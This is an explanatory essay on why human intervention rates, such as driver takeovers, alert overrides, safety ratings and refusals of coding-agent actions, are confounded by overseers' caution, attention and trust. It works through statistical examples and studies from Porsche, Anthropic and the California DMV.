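# Measuring AI reliability from human interventions when overseers differ

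## What an intervention record contains and how overseers differ

Many AI systems work under the supervision of a person who can correct or stop them. A test driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving car, a doctor reads warnings from prescribing software, and a programmer approves or refuses the commands a coding agent proposes. When the person steps in, the software usually logs it. Companies and authorities count the log entries, divide by miles, alerts or sessions, and treat the resulting rate as a measure of the system's reliability. But this rate also depends on how cautious the person is, how well they know the system, whether they are watching, and how much they trust it.

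Suppose two safety drivers each test the same car, with the same software, for 1,000 miles on the same city loop. The first takes over 10 times and the second 30 times. The second driver may have noticed dangerous moments that the first let pass, avoiding a crash only by luck. The second may also have braked for cyclists whom the car had already detected and would have given plenty of room. Both could be true, so we can't tell from the totals alone which driver's count better reflects the car's reliability.

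Developers look at intervention figures when they decide whether a new version is ready for release. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of its coding agent Claude Code, tracks human interventions per session among the company's own staff, alongside the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks. Regulators have used takeover counts to monitor road tests, although California has now replaced its broad count with a narrower one, for reasons given in the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Hospitals use override figures to choose which alerts to keep, and buyers may use them to compare vendors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs as they appear, from the slower work of developers who watch for drift and compliance officers who enforce rules. Intervention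 statistics carry information from the real-time overseers to developers and officials, who may know nothing about the person who intervened.

### Basic terms

Here, an *overseer* is a person who watches an AI system's actions or outputs and can correct, reject or stop them. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight more narrowly, as deliberate work that an organisation assigns to people and trains them to do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act describes that kind of overseer for high-risk uses. As Langer, Lazar and Baum summarise it, overseers should be able to override an output, halt the system in a safe state and stay aware of their own tendency to over-trust it. The wider definition fits the records better, because datasets also include takeovers by owners of cars with lane-keeping, whom nobody appoints as overseers.

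An *intervention* is any recorded act by which an overseer stops, overrides, rejects or takes over from the system. A driver who holds a foot over the brake without pressing it has not intervened, and neither has an engineer who retrains the model a month later, though Gaube and colleagues would count the retraining.

A *fault* is a system action that would have caused harm or broken a stated requirement if nobody had intervened. Once a driver brakes, for example, no one can see what the car would have done otherwise. Some interventions therefore happen when there was no fault, and some faults go unrecorded because nobody intervened.

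*Exposure* is the amount of system activity the overseer watched, measured in miles, hours, alerts or decisions. An intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by exposure.

### Four kinds of record

Takeover records come from vehicles that can steer and control their own speed. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected them from drivers using driver assistance on ordinary roads. Each entry marks a moment when the assistance switches from engaged to disengaged. Many of these moments are unrelated to danger, such as when the driver wants to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light that the system cannot handle. Wang and Zhou flagged these with rules and then had reviewers watch the video before they analysed the rest. The recorded time can also be later than the driver's first action, because a driver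 can press the pedal while the assistance is still active and the system disengages only afterwards.

Companies testing more highly automated cars in California had to send the state a yearly report of their disengagements. The report listed who initiated each disengagement (the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and included a free-text description of the cause. When the system hands back control by itself, no overseer has made a judgment, so the entry does not count as an intervention here. For the other disengagements, *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) lists caution, personal preference and courtesy to other road users as reasons, along with urgent situations and software errors. Taking over to let a bus pull out produces the same kind of entry as taking over to prevent a crash.

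Clinical alerts appear when a doctor or nurse prescribes a drug that interacts with another, or opens the file of a patient who is due for a vaccine. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied such alerts in primary-care clinics in and around New York City. Their data included each alert and the clinician's response. A reminder counted as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it suggested, so a clinician who dismissed the reminder and ordered the same test from another screen would not count as having accepted it. Overriding an alert may also be good medicine, for instance when the doctor already knows about the interaction and is monitoring the patient for it.

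A driver who takes over from an automated car rejects the machine's action, while a doctor who overrides a prescribing alert rejects a warning about the doctor's own action. A driver who has stopped paying attention therefore takes over too rarely, whereas a doctor who has stopped reading the alerts overrides too many of them. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, warn that complying with a decision aid and taking over from an autonomous system may not be comparable behaviours, since refusing a recommendation is a yes-or-no choice and taking over means deciding whether to assume complete control.

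Annotators' safety ratings look less like interventions. A developer shows paid raters a chatbot's answer and asks them to mark it safe or unsafe, or to rate it on a scale, usually with written guidelines. Each entry is one rater's judgement of one answer. Marking an answer unsafe rejects it, but typically after the chatbot has already produced it, so the rater isn't interrupting an action or responding to an emergency. The practical advantage of ratings is that many people can judge the same answer, whereas two drivers can hardly judge the same moment in traffic.

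The newest records come from AI agents, which Anthropic defines as AI systems with tools that let them take actions such as running code or sending messages. Users can refuse an action when the agent asks for permission, or interrupt the agent while it is working. Anthropic found that users often interrupt because the agent lacks technical context or is slow, or because they already have what they need or have changed their minds about the task. Few of those reasons point to a fault in the sense defined above. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users refuse the agent's plans far more readily than its individual commands. If a log mixes the two, its refusal rate will rise when plans make up a larger share of what the agent proposes.

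### Caution, familiarity, attention and trust

*Caution* is how little evidence of trouble an overseer needs before intervening. The idea comes from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions made on noisy evidence. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, separates a person's ability to tell signal from noise from the criterion they set, which is the strength of evidence at which they say yes. He imagines two people in a memory test. One correctly recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The other scores 98% and 50%. In the simplest version of the theory, the ability to discriminate is

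d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. That gives about 2.0 for both people. They are equally good at telling old faces from new, and the second simply says yes on weaker evidence.

The two safety drivers can differ in a similar way. Faults are rare, so almost all of a driver's chances to intervene come when there is no fault, and the false-alarm rate largely determines the total number of interventions. False-alarm rates of 50% and 16% differ roughly threefold without any difference in skill, although no driver takes over in half of all faultless moments. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same distinction to people who look for errors in AI outputs, using the terms sensitivity and response bias.

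Instructions and incentives can change an overseer's criterion. Khan and colleagues note that test drivers in California had orders to disengage if they had any doubt, so some of a driver's apparent caution is really the employer's. More cautious overseers take over more often, give more unsafe ratings and refuse more commands. But a more cautious clinician overrides fewer alerts, because they need less evidence of danger to the patient to heed a warning.

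*Familiarity*, meaning experience with the particular system, can make overseers intervene more or less often. A driver who knows the car stops reacting to odd manoeuvres that always end well, but also learns which junction it handles badly and takes over before reaching it. Anthropic found that experienced users of its agent let more actions through without approval but also interrupted more often, probably because they had stopped checking every step and begun to watch the work as a whole. The direction of the effect therefore depends on which act the log counts. For alerts, Ancker and colleagues separate two ideas often grouped as "alert fatigue": too many uninformative alerts at once, and a response that weakens as an alert gets older. They found that repeated alerts were associated with lower acceptance, but found no steady decline in acceptance of newly introduced alerts.

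*Attention* usually raises the number of takeovers, since an overseer has to notice trouble before acting on it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how people get worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they spend on a task. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, both experts and novices can become complacent, monitoring too little and missing failures as a result, and this is more likely when the system rarely fails. A better car can therefore show fewer takeovers both because it makes fewer mistakes and because its driver misses a larger share of those it does make. Users of agents also drift into approving everything, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

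*Trust* is harder to infer from the log, because it is an attitude and the log records only behaviour. Kohn and colleagues treat intervention as a sign of distrust, since people take over when they trust the automation less than themselves to do the job. They add that a busy operator may leave a system alone for lack of time, without trusting it much. More trust should mean fewer interventions of every kind, which can be good or bad. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) follows the researchers Okamura and Yamada in comparing trust with the system's actual reliability. People over-trust a system when their trust exceeds its reliability, and under-trust it when their trust falls short, which creates needless work. Trust also affects interventions through attention. In a driving simulator, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated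 and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that people who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it.

Railway signallers offer a real counterpart to the two drivers. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed experienced British signallers who supervise software that sets routes for trains. Some signallers intervened much more than others at the same workstation and the same time of day, with practically the same trains. Those who intervened least reported more trust in the software and a better understanding of it, but the study cannot show whether this trust and understanding came before or after their low rate of intervention.

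The usual directions, with the doubtful ones marked, are these:

| Overseer has | Takeovers | Alert overrides | "Unsafe" ratings | Refusals and interruptions of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more caution | more | fewer | more | more |
| more familiarity | unclear | unclear | unclear | fewer refusals, more interruptions |
| less attention | fewer | usually more | unclear: depends on the easiest answer | fewer |
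| more trust | fewer | fewer | fewer, if the rater knows the system | fewer |

### Noise and confounding

Differences between overseers do not always spoil a comparison. If the car company randomly assigns drivers to test the old or new software, differences between drivers make both averages less certain but do not favour either version in advance. Adding more drivers reduces this noise. Extra miles from the same few drivers help much less, because a cautious driver mostly stays cautious. People also vary from day to day. Balfe and colleagues watched one signaller twice at the same workstation, with trains running smoothly both times, and saw very different amounts of intervention, which they could not explain.

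Now suppose the company gives the old software to the driver who took over 10 times per 1,000 miles and the new software to the cautious driver, who took over 30 times. If the new version halves any driver's takeovers, the cautious driver now takes over 15 times, and the improved car looks 50% worse than the old one. The driver is a *confounder*, something that affects the intervention rate and also differs between the systems being compared, so its effect looks like a difference between the systems. Driving more miles this way would narrow the error bars but would not remove the bias.

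The same thing can happen between companies, if one tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt and another tells them to wait. It can also happen between sites. The signalling centres that Balfe and colleagues visited differed in track layout and traffic as well as in staff, so a gap between two centres could come from any of these. Comparisons over time have the same problem. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's user base was growing and changing during its study, so later figures came partly from different people. In August 2026 the company also began to make an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, instead of asking the user to approve each action. Counts of refused commands from July and September could then differ a good deal even if the agent and its users had stayed the same.

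## What an intervention rate measures

Overseers intervene at some of a system's faults and also, now and then, when nothing is wrong. An intervention rate adds the two together. For one overseer, labelled j, the expected rate is

f × s_j + (1 − f) × a_j.

Here f is the *fault rate*, the share of the system's decisions that are faults. The *catch rate*, s_j, is the share of faults at which overseer j intervenes. The *needless-intervention rate*, a_j, is the share of faultless decisions at which overseer j intervenes. Of all decisions, the share that are caught faults is f × s_j, and the share that are needless interventions is (1 − f) × a_j.

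Epidemiologists use the same equation for medical tests that make mistakes. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) derives it with f as the proportion truly infected, s as the test's chance of flagging an infected animal, and a as its chance of flagging a healthy one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

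Both s and a can vary for the same person. Gaube and colleagues point out that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are hidden, late or scattered, so the same driver may catch fewer faults with a worse display. Needless interventions depend partly on how the system behaves when it is working properly. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, include among these takeovers prompted by an uncomfortable ride or by a driver's doubt that the car could handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where the overseers are language models, argues that a more detailed account of how an answer was produced gives overseers more to verify, which makes them more likely to reject correct work.

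The equation also needs a unit. Alerts and proposed commands arrive one at a time, but driving is continuous, so an analyst has to divide it into miles or seconds before calculating the share that contained a fault. A needless-intervention rate of 5% per mile means one needless takeover every 20 miles, while 5% per second means one every 20 seconds.

### Two systems compared

Suppose system A commits 10 faults in 1,000 decisions. Its cautious overseers catch 90% of the faults (s = 0.9) and intervene at 5% of faultless decisions (a = 0.05). System B commits 20 faults in as many decisions. Its trusting overseers catch half the faults (s = 0.5) and intervene at only 0.5% of faultless decisions (a = 0.005).

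| Per 1,000 decisions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 10 | 20 |
| Caught faults | 9 | 10 |
| Needless interventions | 49.5 | 4.9 |
| Interventions in the log | 58.5 | 14.9 |
| Missed faults | 1 | 10 |

B fails twice as often as A, and the overseers miss 10 of B's faults but only 1 of A's. Yet anyone who saw only the log would think B was about four times as reliable as A.

About 85% of A's interventions are needless, which makes its intervention rate a poor guide to engineering progress. If the developers halved A's faults, the count would drop by only 7%, from 58.5 to about 54. It would drop by 17% if the developers changed nothing but the overseers became slightly less cautious, so that a fell from 5% to 4% while they still caught the same faults.

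The two groups of overseers differ less in skill than in caution. Signal detection theory's measure of discrimination, d′, is about 2.9 for A's overseers and 2.6 for B's. Suppose B's overseers kept their skill but became cautious enough to intervene at 5% of faultless decisions. Under the simplest version of the theory, they would then catch about 82% of faults, and B would show about 65 interventions per 1,000 decisions. The ranking would be right, although B would look only slightly worse than A. The design of a decision aid could also cause such a shift. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that design can change how much evidence users require, and found that expertise did not protect them from this.

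An obvious remedy is to leave needless interventions out of the count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that some car companies did this themselves, by not reporting manual disengagements they considered unnecessary. The California DMV is attempting it by regulation. The old reports had included precautionary and routine takeovers, so the DMV now asks only for takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. But the old rule was already fairly narrow on paper, covering detected failures and takeovers that safety required, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Needless interventions can still be counted under a narrow definition, because someone has to judge what safety required.

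Even if every needless intervention were correctly identified and removed, the comparison between A and B would still be misleading. A would have 9 interventions and B would have 10, so they would look almost equally reliable, because the log would still lack the 10 faults that B's overseers missed.

### Why counts alone cannot settle the fault rate

A much better system would also produce B's 14.9 interventions per 1,000 decisions if its overseers caught more faults. With the same 0.5% rate of needless intervention, but 90% of faults caught instead of half, about 11 faults per 1,000 decisions would give the same count, made up of roughly 10 caught faults and 4.9 needless interventions. A system with no faults would also match it if its overseers intervened needlessly at 1.49% of decisions. A longer log would make the estimate of the intervention rate more precise, but it would not help distinguish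 between 0, 11 and 20 faults per 1,000 decisions.

Any fault rate f is consistent with any observed intervention rate r. Suppose the overseer intervenes in a share r of the faulty decisions and the same share r of the faultless ones. The expected intervention rate is then f × r + (1 − f) × r, which equals r for every f. Lewis and Torgerson explain that the data supply one number for an equation with three unknowns.

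Most real overseers do better than intervening at random, but the intervention log does not show this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, makes this point about human reviewers. If the record contains only accept or reject, nobody can tell whether a reviewer examined a result or accepted it without checking.

Rearranging the equation shows how much the count responds to faults:

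r = a + f × (s − a).

Each additional fault adds s − a interventions on average, which is 0.85 for A's overseers and about 0.5 for B's. For a driver who has fallen asleep, s and a are both 0. For a clinician who dismisses every alert, both are 1, if we count an alert as a fault when following it would be wrong. In both cases, the number of interventions doesn't depend on how reliable the system is.

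In a real case described in *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), the overseer was an automated check meant to stop faulty versions of a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. It reacted only when the chatbot crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so its catch rate for most other defects was zero. In another set of 220 conversations, a language model that graded the chatbot noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check never read those notes. A catch rate therefore has to cover every step from noticing a fault to recording an intervention. The same would apply to a safety driver who reports a problem to a colleague but doesn't brake.

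### What would settle it

When s and a are known, the equation can be turned round:

f = (r − a) / (s − a).

For system A this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 1%, which is correct. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It is very sensitive to errors in a when faults are rare. If we assumed that A's overseers had a needless-intervention rate of 4.5% instead of 5%, the estimate would rise from 10 to 16 faults per 1,000 decisions. At 6% it would be negative. Lewis and Torgerson take an impossible estimate as proof that the assumed accuracy is wrong for the population being studied, but chance alone can produce one when the record is short.

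Several kinds of extra information could help:

- **The overseers' responses to cases with known answers**, such as planted faults. These supply s, and known faultless cases supply a. Lee and colleagues work through an AI judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. It needs about 200 human-labelled answers before the interval for a model's accuracy is narrower than 10 percentage points. That may do for a benchmark, but it is far too wide for a fault rate near 1%.
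- **A careful review of randomly chosen decisions**, including those where nobody intervened. This estimates f directly, but 1,000 reviewed decisions from system A would contain only about 10 faults.
- **Independent judgements of the same decisions by several overseers.** Lewis and Torgerson explain the arithmetic, which goes back to the statisticians Hui and Walter. Three overseers who each say yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers, and so seven independent counts. The unknowns are one fault rate, three catch rates and three needless-intervention rates, also seven. Two overseers suffice if they both judge two sets of decisions with different fault rates. Both designs assume that the overseers err independently, which fails if they all miss the same subtle faults.
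- **Defensible limits on s and a.** If B's overseers catch between 50% and 90% of faults and intervene needlessly at no more than 1% of faultless decisions, its 14.9 interventions imply somewhere between 6 and 30 faults per 1,000. The range is wide, but it rules out a faultless system.
- **Events that do not depend on an overseer's decision to act.** According to the California State Assembly, companies testing automated cars in the state must now report hard braking by the car above a set threshold. Even this count is not wholly independent of the driver, since a cautious one may take over before the car brakes.

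A developer who compares two systems needs separate values of s and a for each, because the same overseer may find one system's faults easier to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using shared error rates can make a comparison worse. On a set of biology questions, the language model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of two AI judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, Gemma's apparent deficit grew to 33 and 22 points. Using separate error rates in the same formula avoided this confidently wrong result, but the margins of error became too wide to be useful.

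### How much a large record is worth

Ten thousand decisions sound like a large sample. If 20 overseers made 500 each, though, the decisions are not independent, because a cautious person tends to be cautious 500 times. The variance of the average intervention rate is then larger than it would be for independent decisions, by a factor called the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of decisions per overseer, and ρ is the *between-overseer share*, the fraction of the total variance in decisions to intervene that comes from differences between overseers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling.

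If ρ = 0.11, a value from data on clinicians who override alerts, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.11, or about 56. The 10,000 decisions then carry only as much information as about 179 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 7.5 times as wide (the square root of 56). If A's log showed a rate of 5.85%, an analyst who ignored the clustering would report a margin of about half a percentage point either way. If ρ were also 0.11 for that log, the correct margin would be about 3.4 points.

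Longer shifts would add little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that repeated judgements from one source are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. On one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same language model were worth fewer than two independent ratings. With ρ = 0.11, the limit is about nine independent decisions per overseer, so 20 overseers can supply at most about 182, however long they watch. Spreading the same 10,000 decisions across 200 people instead of 20 would raise the effective number of independent decisions from 179 to about 1,565.

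The calculation assumes that:

- the overseers are a fair sample of the people whose behaviour matters, and act independently of one another. A company that only wants to know how often these particular 20 people intervene does not face the same loss.
- any two decisions by the same overseer are equally correlated, whether they are a minute or a month apart.
- everyone makes the same number of decisions. The plan of a stroke study, *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, uses a version of the formula for unequal groups. If the standard deviation of the overseers' workloads were half the average workload, the 179 would fall to about 144.
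- workload is unrelated to the tendency to intervene. This fails if a company gives its calmest drivers the most miles. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found a link between group size and outcome in its own data, where the simple formula overstated the spread: it predicted 5.55 times the standard deviation for independent data, against 4.46 when measured by resampling.

The value of ρ may also be quite different for drivers or programmers. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives 0 to 0.20 as the usual range for such correlations, with many exceptions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the design effect to safety tests built from families of similar prompts. It describes the design effect as a first approximation and a model that includes the correlation as preferable.

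The loss shrinks when the same people watch both systems, because each person's caution then affects both rates and largely cancels out of the difference between them. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* explains this for medical trials in which whole groups of patients switch treatments. More data without shared overseers would make the earlier comparison more misleading, since 58.5 and 14.9 are already the long-run rates for A and B.

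### A trend without a change in the system

Suppose system A's fault rate stays at 10 per 1,000 decisions all year. Its cautious overseers intervene 58.5 times per 1,000 decisions. Overseers as trusting as B's would intervene about 10 times, half of them needlessly. During the year, the company gives a growing share of the work to trusting overseers.

| Quarter | Work done by cautious overseers | Faults per 1,000 | Interventions per 1,000 | Missed faults per 1,000 |
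|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10 | 48.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 60% | 10 | 39.1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 40% | 10 | 29.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 20% | 10 | 19.7 | 4.2 |

Interventions fall by 60%, which on a chart would look like a year of steady progress, while the number of missed faults more than doubles. If the system had also got worse, reaching 20 faults by the fourth quarter, interventions would still have dropped by almost half, to 25.3. Conversely, a stable car may appear to deteriorate when a company hires a group of cautious new drivers.

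The same thing can happen with the same drivers if they grow more trusting or less attentive. Zhao and colleagues think this is likely when a car really improves, which can make the improvement look much larger than it is. If system A halved its faults to 5 while its cautious overseers became as trusting as B's, interventions would fall by 87%. But missed faults would rise from 1 to 2.5, so people on the road would be worse off even though the car had improved.

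Zhao and colleagues reject the trend in disengagements as evidence of safety. In earlier work they fitted forecasting models to 51 months of disengagement data from Waymo, the self-driving car company, and they still consider such forecasts useful for planning road tests. But a regulator has to decide about the current software, and one bad update can undo years of improvement before the change shows up in the figures. They also worry that companies judged by their disengagement rate will work on lowering the rate instead of improving safety.

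Breaking the count down by overseer would show that the mix of overseers changed in the table, because each person's rate stays constant and only their share of the work changes. It would not help if individual overseers relaxed over the year, because one driver's falling rate could mean a better car, a less watchful driver or both.

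## How much drivers differ in taking over from automation

A takeover log shows that a driver stepped in, but rarely why. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024), engineers at the carmaker Porsche asked drivers to explain each intervention aloud. They lent employees a test car for a week of commuting in south-western Germany. The car controlled only its speed. It kept to the legal limit, slowed for curves and roundabouts, and followed the vehicle ahead. The driver steered and also had to deal with red lights and giving way, which the software was not designed to handle.

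Participants used the system as much as they could but took over whenever they felt the need. After each intervention, they used a phone in the car to record what they had done, where, why, and what they would have preferred. Pressing a pedal and changing the set speed both counted as interventions. Twenty-six people took part, but the researchers excluded the data of nine because of poor annotations, faulty data loggers and similar problems. The remaining 17 made 165 drives over 4,334 km and intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes.

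| Reason for intervening | Each driver weighted equally | All interventions pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% | about 58% |
| Traffic outside the software's design | 27.7% | 24.0% |
| Wrong data from the map, camera or radar | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Unintentional, unknown or other | 6.0% | 6.5% |

Only about one intervention in eight corrected a mistake by the car, such as missing the vehicle ahead or misreading a speed limit. Drivers made roughly 9 of these corrections per 100 km, out of 77 interventions of all kinds. Preference interventions made up a larger share of the pooled total than of the average driver's total. The drivers who intervened most must therefore have tended to have a larger share of preference interventions, so their high counts are weak evidence of a worse car.

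The drivers' preferences differed a lot. Setting the speed above the legal limit was the most common correction, but two of the 17 drivers never did it, and only three ever used the lever to set the speed below the limit. Some drivers liked to speed up before reaching the sign for a higher limit, and five people made more than half of these corrections. Others braked later than the car did when approaching a lower limit. Six people made more than 80% of those corrections, over seven times as many per person as the other eleven.

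Even if all 17 drivers were alike, some would have more of these events than others by chance. The study's percentages imply roughly 110 late decelerations, and the six drivers with the most would have about half of them by chance. Their actual share was above 80%, well above that level. The excess is smaller for early acceleration, where the top five would have nearly 40% by chance.

Neither figure proves that the drivers themselves differ this much, because each person drove a different commute. Schwager and colleagues point out that someone whose route has no sharp bends can't correct the car's speed there. Similarly, someone who passes many speed-limit signs has many chances to disagree with the car about them. The figures also don't give the between-overseer share, because calculating it requires each driver's decisions to leave the car alone as well as their decisions to intervene.

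### Familiarity and the reasons for a takeover

Porsche chose people who already knew the system and their route. In trial runs, drivers new to the system had used it more cautiously and began correcting its style only once they were used to it. They also drove more cautiously on unfamiliar roads. A company that hires new test drivers may therefore see style corrections increase over the first weeks even if the car hasn't changed. One week of commuting is too short to show whether the drivers' attention later faded.

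Two earlier studies used Massachusetts Institute of Technology recordings of people using automation in everyday driving. As Schwager and colleagues recount, Gershon, Seaman and colleagues (2021) annotated 428 disengagements by 14 drivers of cars with Cadillac's Super Cruise and classed each by whether it served the plan for the trip, a manoeuvre in traffic or the basic handling of the car. Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to group 739 takeovers by eight Cadillac and eight Tesla drivers according to the takeovers' features. The resulting four groups were normal, braking, accelerating and evasive takeovers.

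Neither dataset contained the drivers' own reasons. The Porsche recordings include them, but rely on drivers describing their own motives correctly. All three studies have many takeovers and few drivers. The 17 commuters averaged 196 interventions each, so the design effect could be large.

### The same road for everyone

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) removed the problem of different commutes in a follow-up, *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They had 43 regular users of driver assistance drive the same 4.5 km of winding country road in a moving simulator. The road contained no situation that the software wasn't designed to handle, so every intervention was voluntary.

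The researchers compared the ordinary speed control with a version that learned from each driver. When a driver pressed a pedal, the new version moved the start of the correction earlier, because people react late. It also set a speed halfway between its own and the driver's, because people overreact. It copied changes to the set speed without adjusting them. After each drive, it used the revised speeds as the starting point for the next.

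An intervention was in force for an average of 54.7% of driving time with the ordinary version and 23.0% with the learning version. Forty of the 43 drivers rated the learning version's choice of speeds more highly.

The fall is partly due to how the researchers counted interventions. Someone who wanted to drive 5 km/h over the limit had to set this again on every drive with the ordinary version. The learning version remembered the setting, and only new changes counted as interventions. Practice may also have contributed, because everyone tried the ordinary version first so that the learning version could learn from their corrections.

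The result still shows how far an intervention rate can fall without any gain in safety. The ordinary version always stayed at or below the legal limit, but the learning version could exceed it if the driver had done so before. If the system is required to keep to the limit, every such excess is a fault. The learning version could commit more of these faults while drivers, whose own driving had taught it to exceed the limit, intervened less.

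The simulator was well suited to measuring how much drivers differ, but Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues report averages. They also describe an earlier analysis of the Porsche commutes, in which individual drivers intervened consistently at particular places but not at every place of the same type. For example, a driver might correct the car's speed in the same two curves on the way to work every day and accept it in the others. It is therefore risky to assume that one person's overseer effect, measured on one route, holds on another.

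### Trust, satisfaction and driving style

Porsche's questionnaire asked about satisfaction, which is related to trust but not the same. The 17 drivers tended to be less satisfied the more often they intervened per minute (rank correlation −0.60). Satisfaction had almost no correlation with the commute's duration or distance. Among the British railway signallers, those who intervened more also tended to trust the automation less.

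Schwager and colleagues also report that satisfaction was significantly related to interventions in situations the system was designed to handle, such as changes of speed on a straight road, but not to interventions that traffic made necessary. They suggest that drivers tolerate having to intervene in situations the system was never meant to handle. The correlations between satisfaction and interventions per minute were −0.53 and −0.32, respectively, but with 17 people the gap is too small to establish a difference. The questionnaire was filled in at the end of the week, so it also cannot show whether dissatisfied people intervene more or frequent interventions make people dissatisfied.

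Driving style is the closest these studies come to personality, and the findings on it conflict. Some of the experiments that Schwager and colleagues review found that both aggressive and defensive drivers prefer defensive automation, while others found that people prefer a car that drives as they do. The experiments are hard to compare because their scenarios differed and many used simulators or put the participant in a passenger seat.

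If people do prefer their own driving style, the same driver could have a high intervention rate in one car and a low one in another. The Porsche system drove defensively, and about 85% of the speed corrections on straight roads were to go faster. A timid driver would have intervened less often than a bold one. In a car that drove aggressively, the timid driver would probably intervene more. Caution in the sense used here predicts takeovers in response to possible danger, but not takeovers out of boredom.

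### What California counted

Professional test drivers are trained and follow instructions, so they should have less reason to take over out of personal preference. Their takeovers became public through California's yearly disengagement reports, which began under rules from 2014. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, the reports covered detected failures and takeovers needed for safe operation.

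Humans started 86% of the disengagements in 2022 and 2023, so the yearly count depended mostly on what drivers thought safety required and much less on failures the software detected in itself.

The companies had objected to the reports for years. FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020), citing Reuters, reported that developers considered them an inaccurate measure of technical progress. The companies had an obvious interest in saying so, but the reports could be gamed, as Zhao and colleagues feared. A company could improve its published figure by telling its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. Waiting may show that the car was about to brake by itself, but if it wasn't, the driver may take over too late.

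The last reports came out in February 2026. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) gave a total of more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025, but no total for disengagements. In it, the DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". According to the California State Assembly, nearly half of the miles, about 4.2 million, had no driver in the car, so no test driver at the wheel could take over.

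The reports also left out all driving under permits for commercial service. Waymo, which held such a permit, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025. As cars became good enough to run without a driver, the reports left out more of their driving. The reports covered only testing, where companies try out new software and harder roads.

### The rules of April 2026

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised the narrower count described earlier on 28 April 2026. For tests with a driver, companies now report each month the takeovers made in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This is a malfunction or degradation, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents reliable driving "on a sustained basis". For cars without a driver, companies report immobilisations, in which the car stops in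 a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away.

The California DMV explains the change by saying that the new data should reflect "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices". This implies that the old figures measured the overseers as well as the cars. The change also removes the penalty for caution, at least in principle, because a driver who takes over from a car that is working properly no longer adds to the count.

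Someone has to decide what counts as a failure. Suppose a test car whose sensors and computers are all working detects a cyclist but starts to pass too closely, and the driver brakes. One company might conclude that its software cannot reliably handle cyclists and report a failure. Another might decide that a single misjudgement did not prevent the car from driving reliably on a sustained basis, and report nothing. If the car would have hit the cyclist, the misjudgement was a fault regardless of how the company classifies it.

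The figures also still depend on the driver's behaviour, since the rule covers only failures to which a driver responded. Imagine two companies whose cars each suffer 100 failures. Drivers at the first company take over in 90 of them, and reviewers classify 80% of those as reportable, which makes 72 reports. Drivers at the second take over in 60, and reviewers classify half of those as reportable, which makes 30. The cars are equally reliable, but the first company's look more than twice as bad because its drivers are more attentive and its reviewers more honest.

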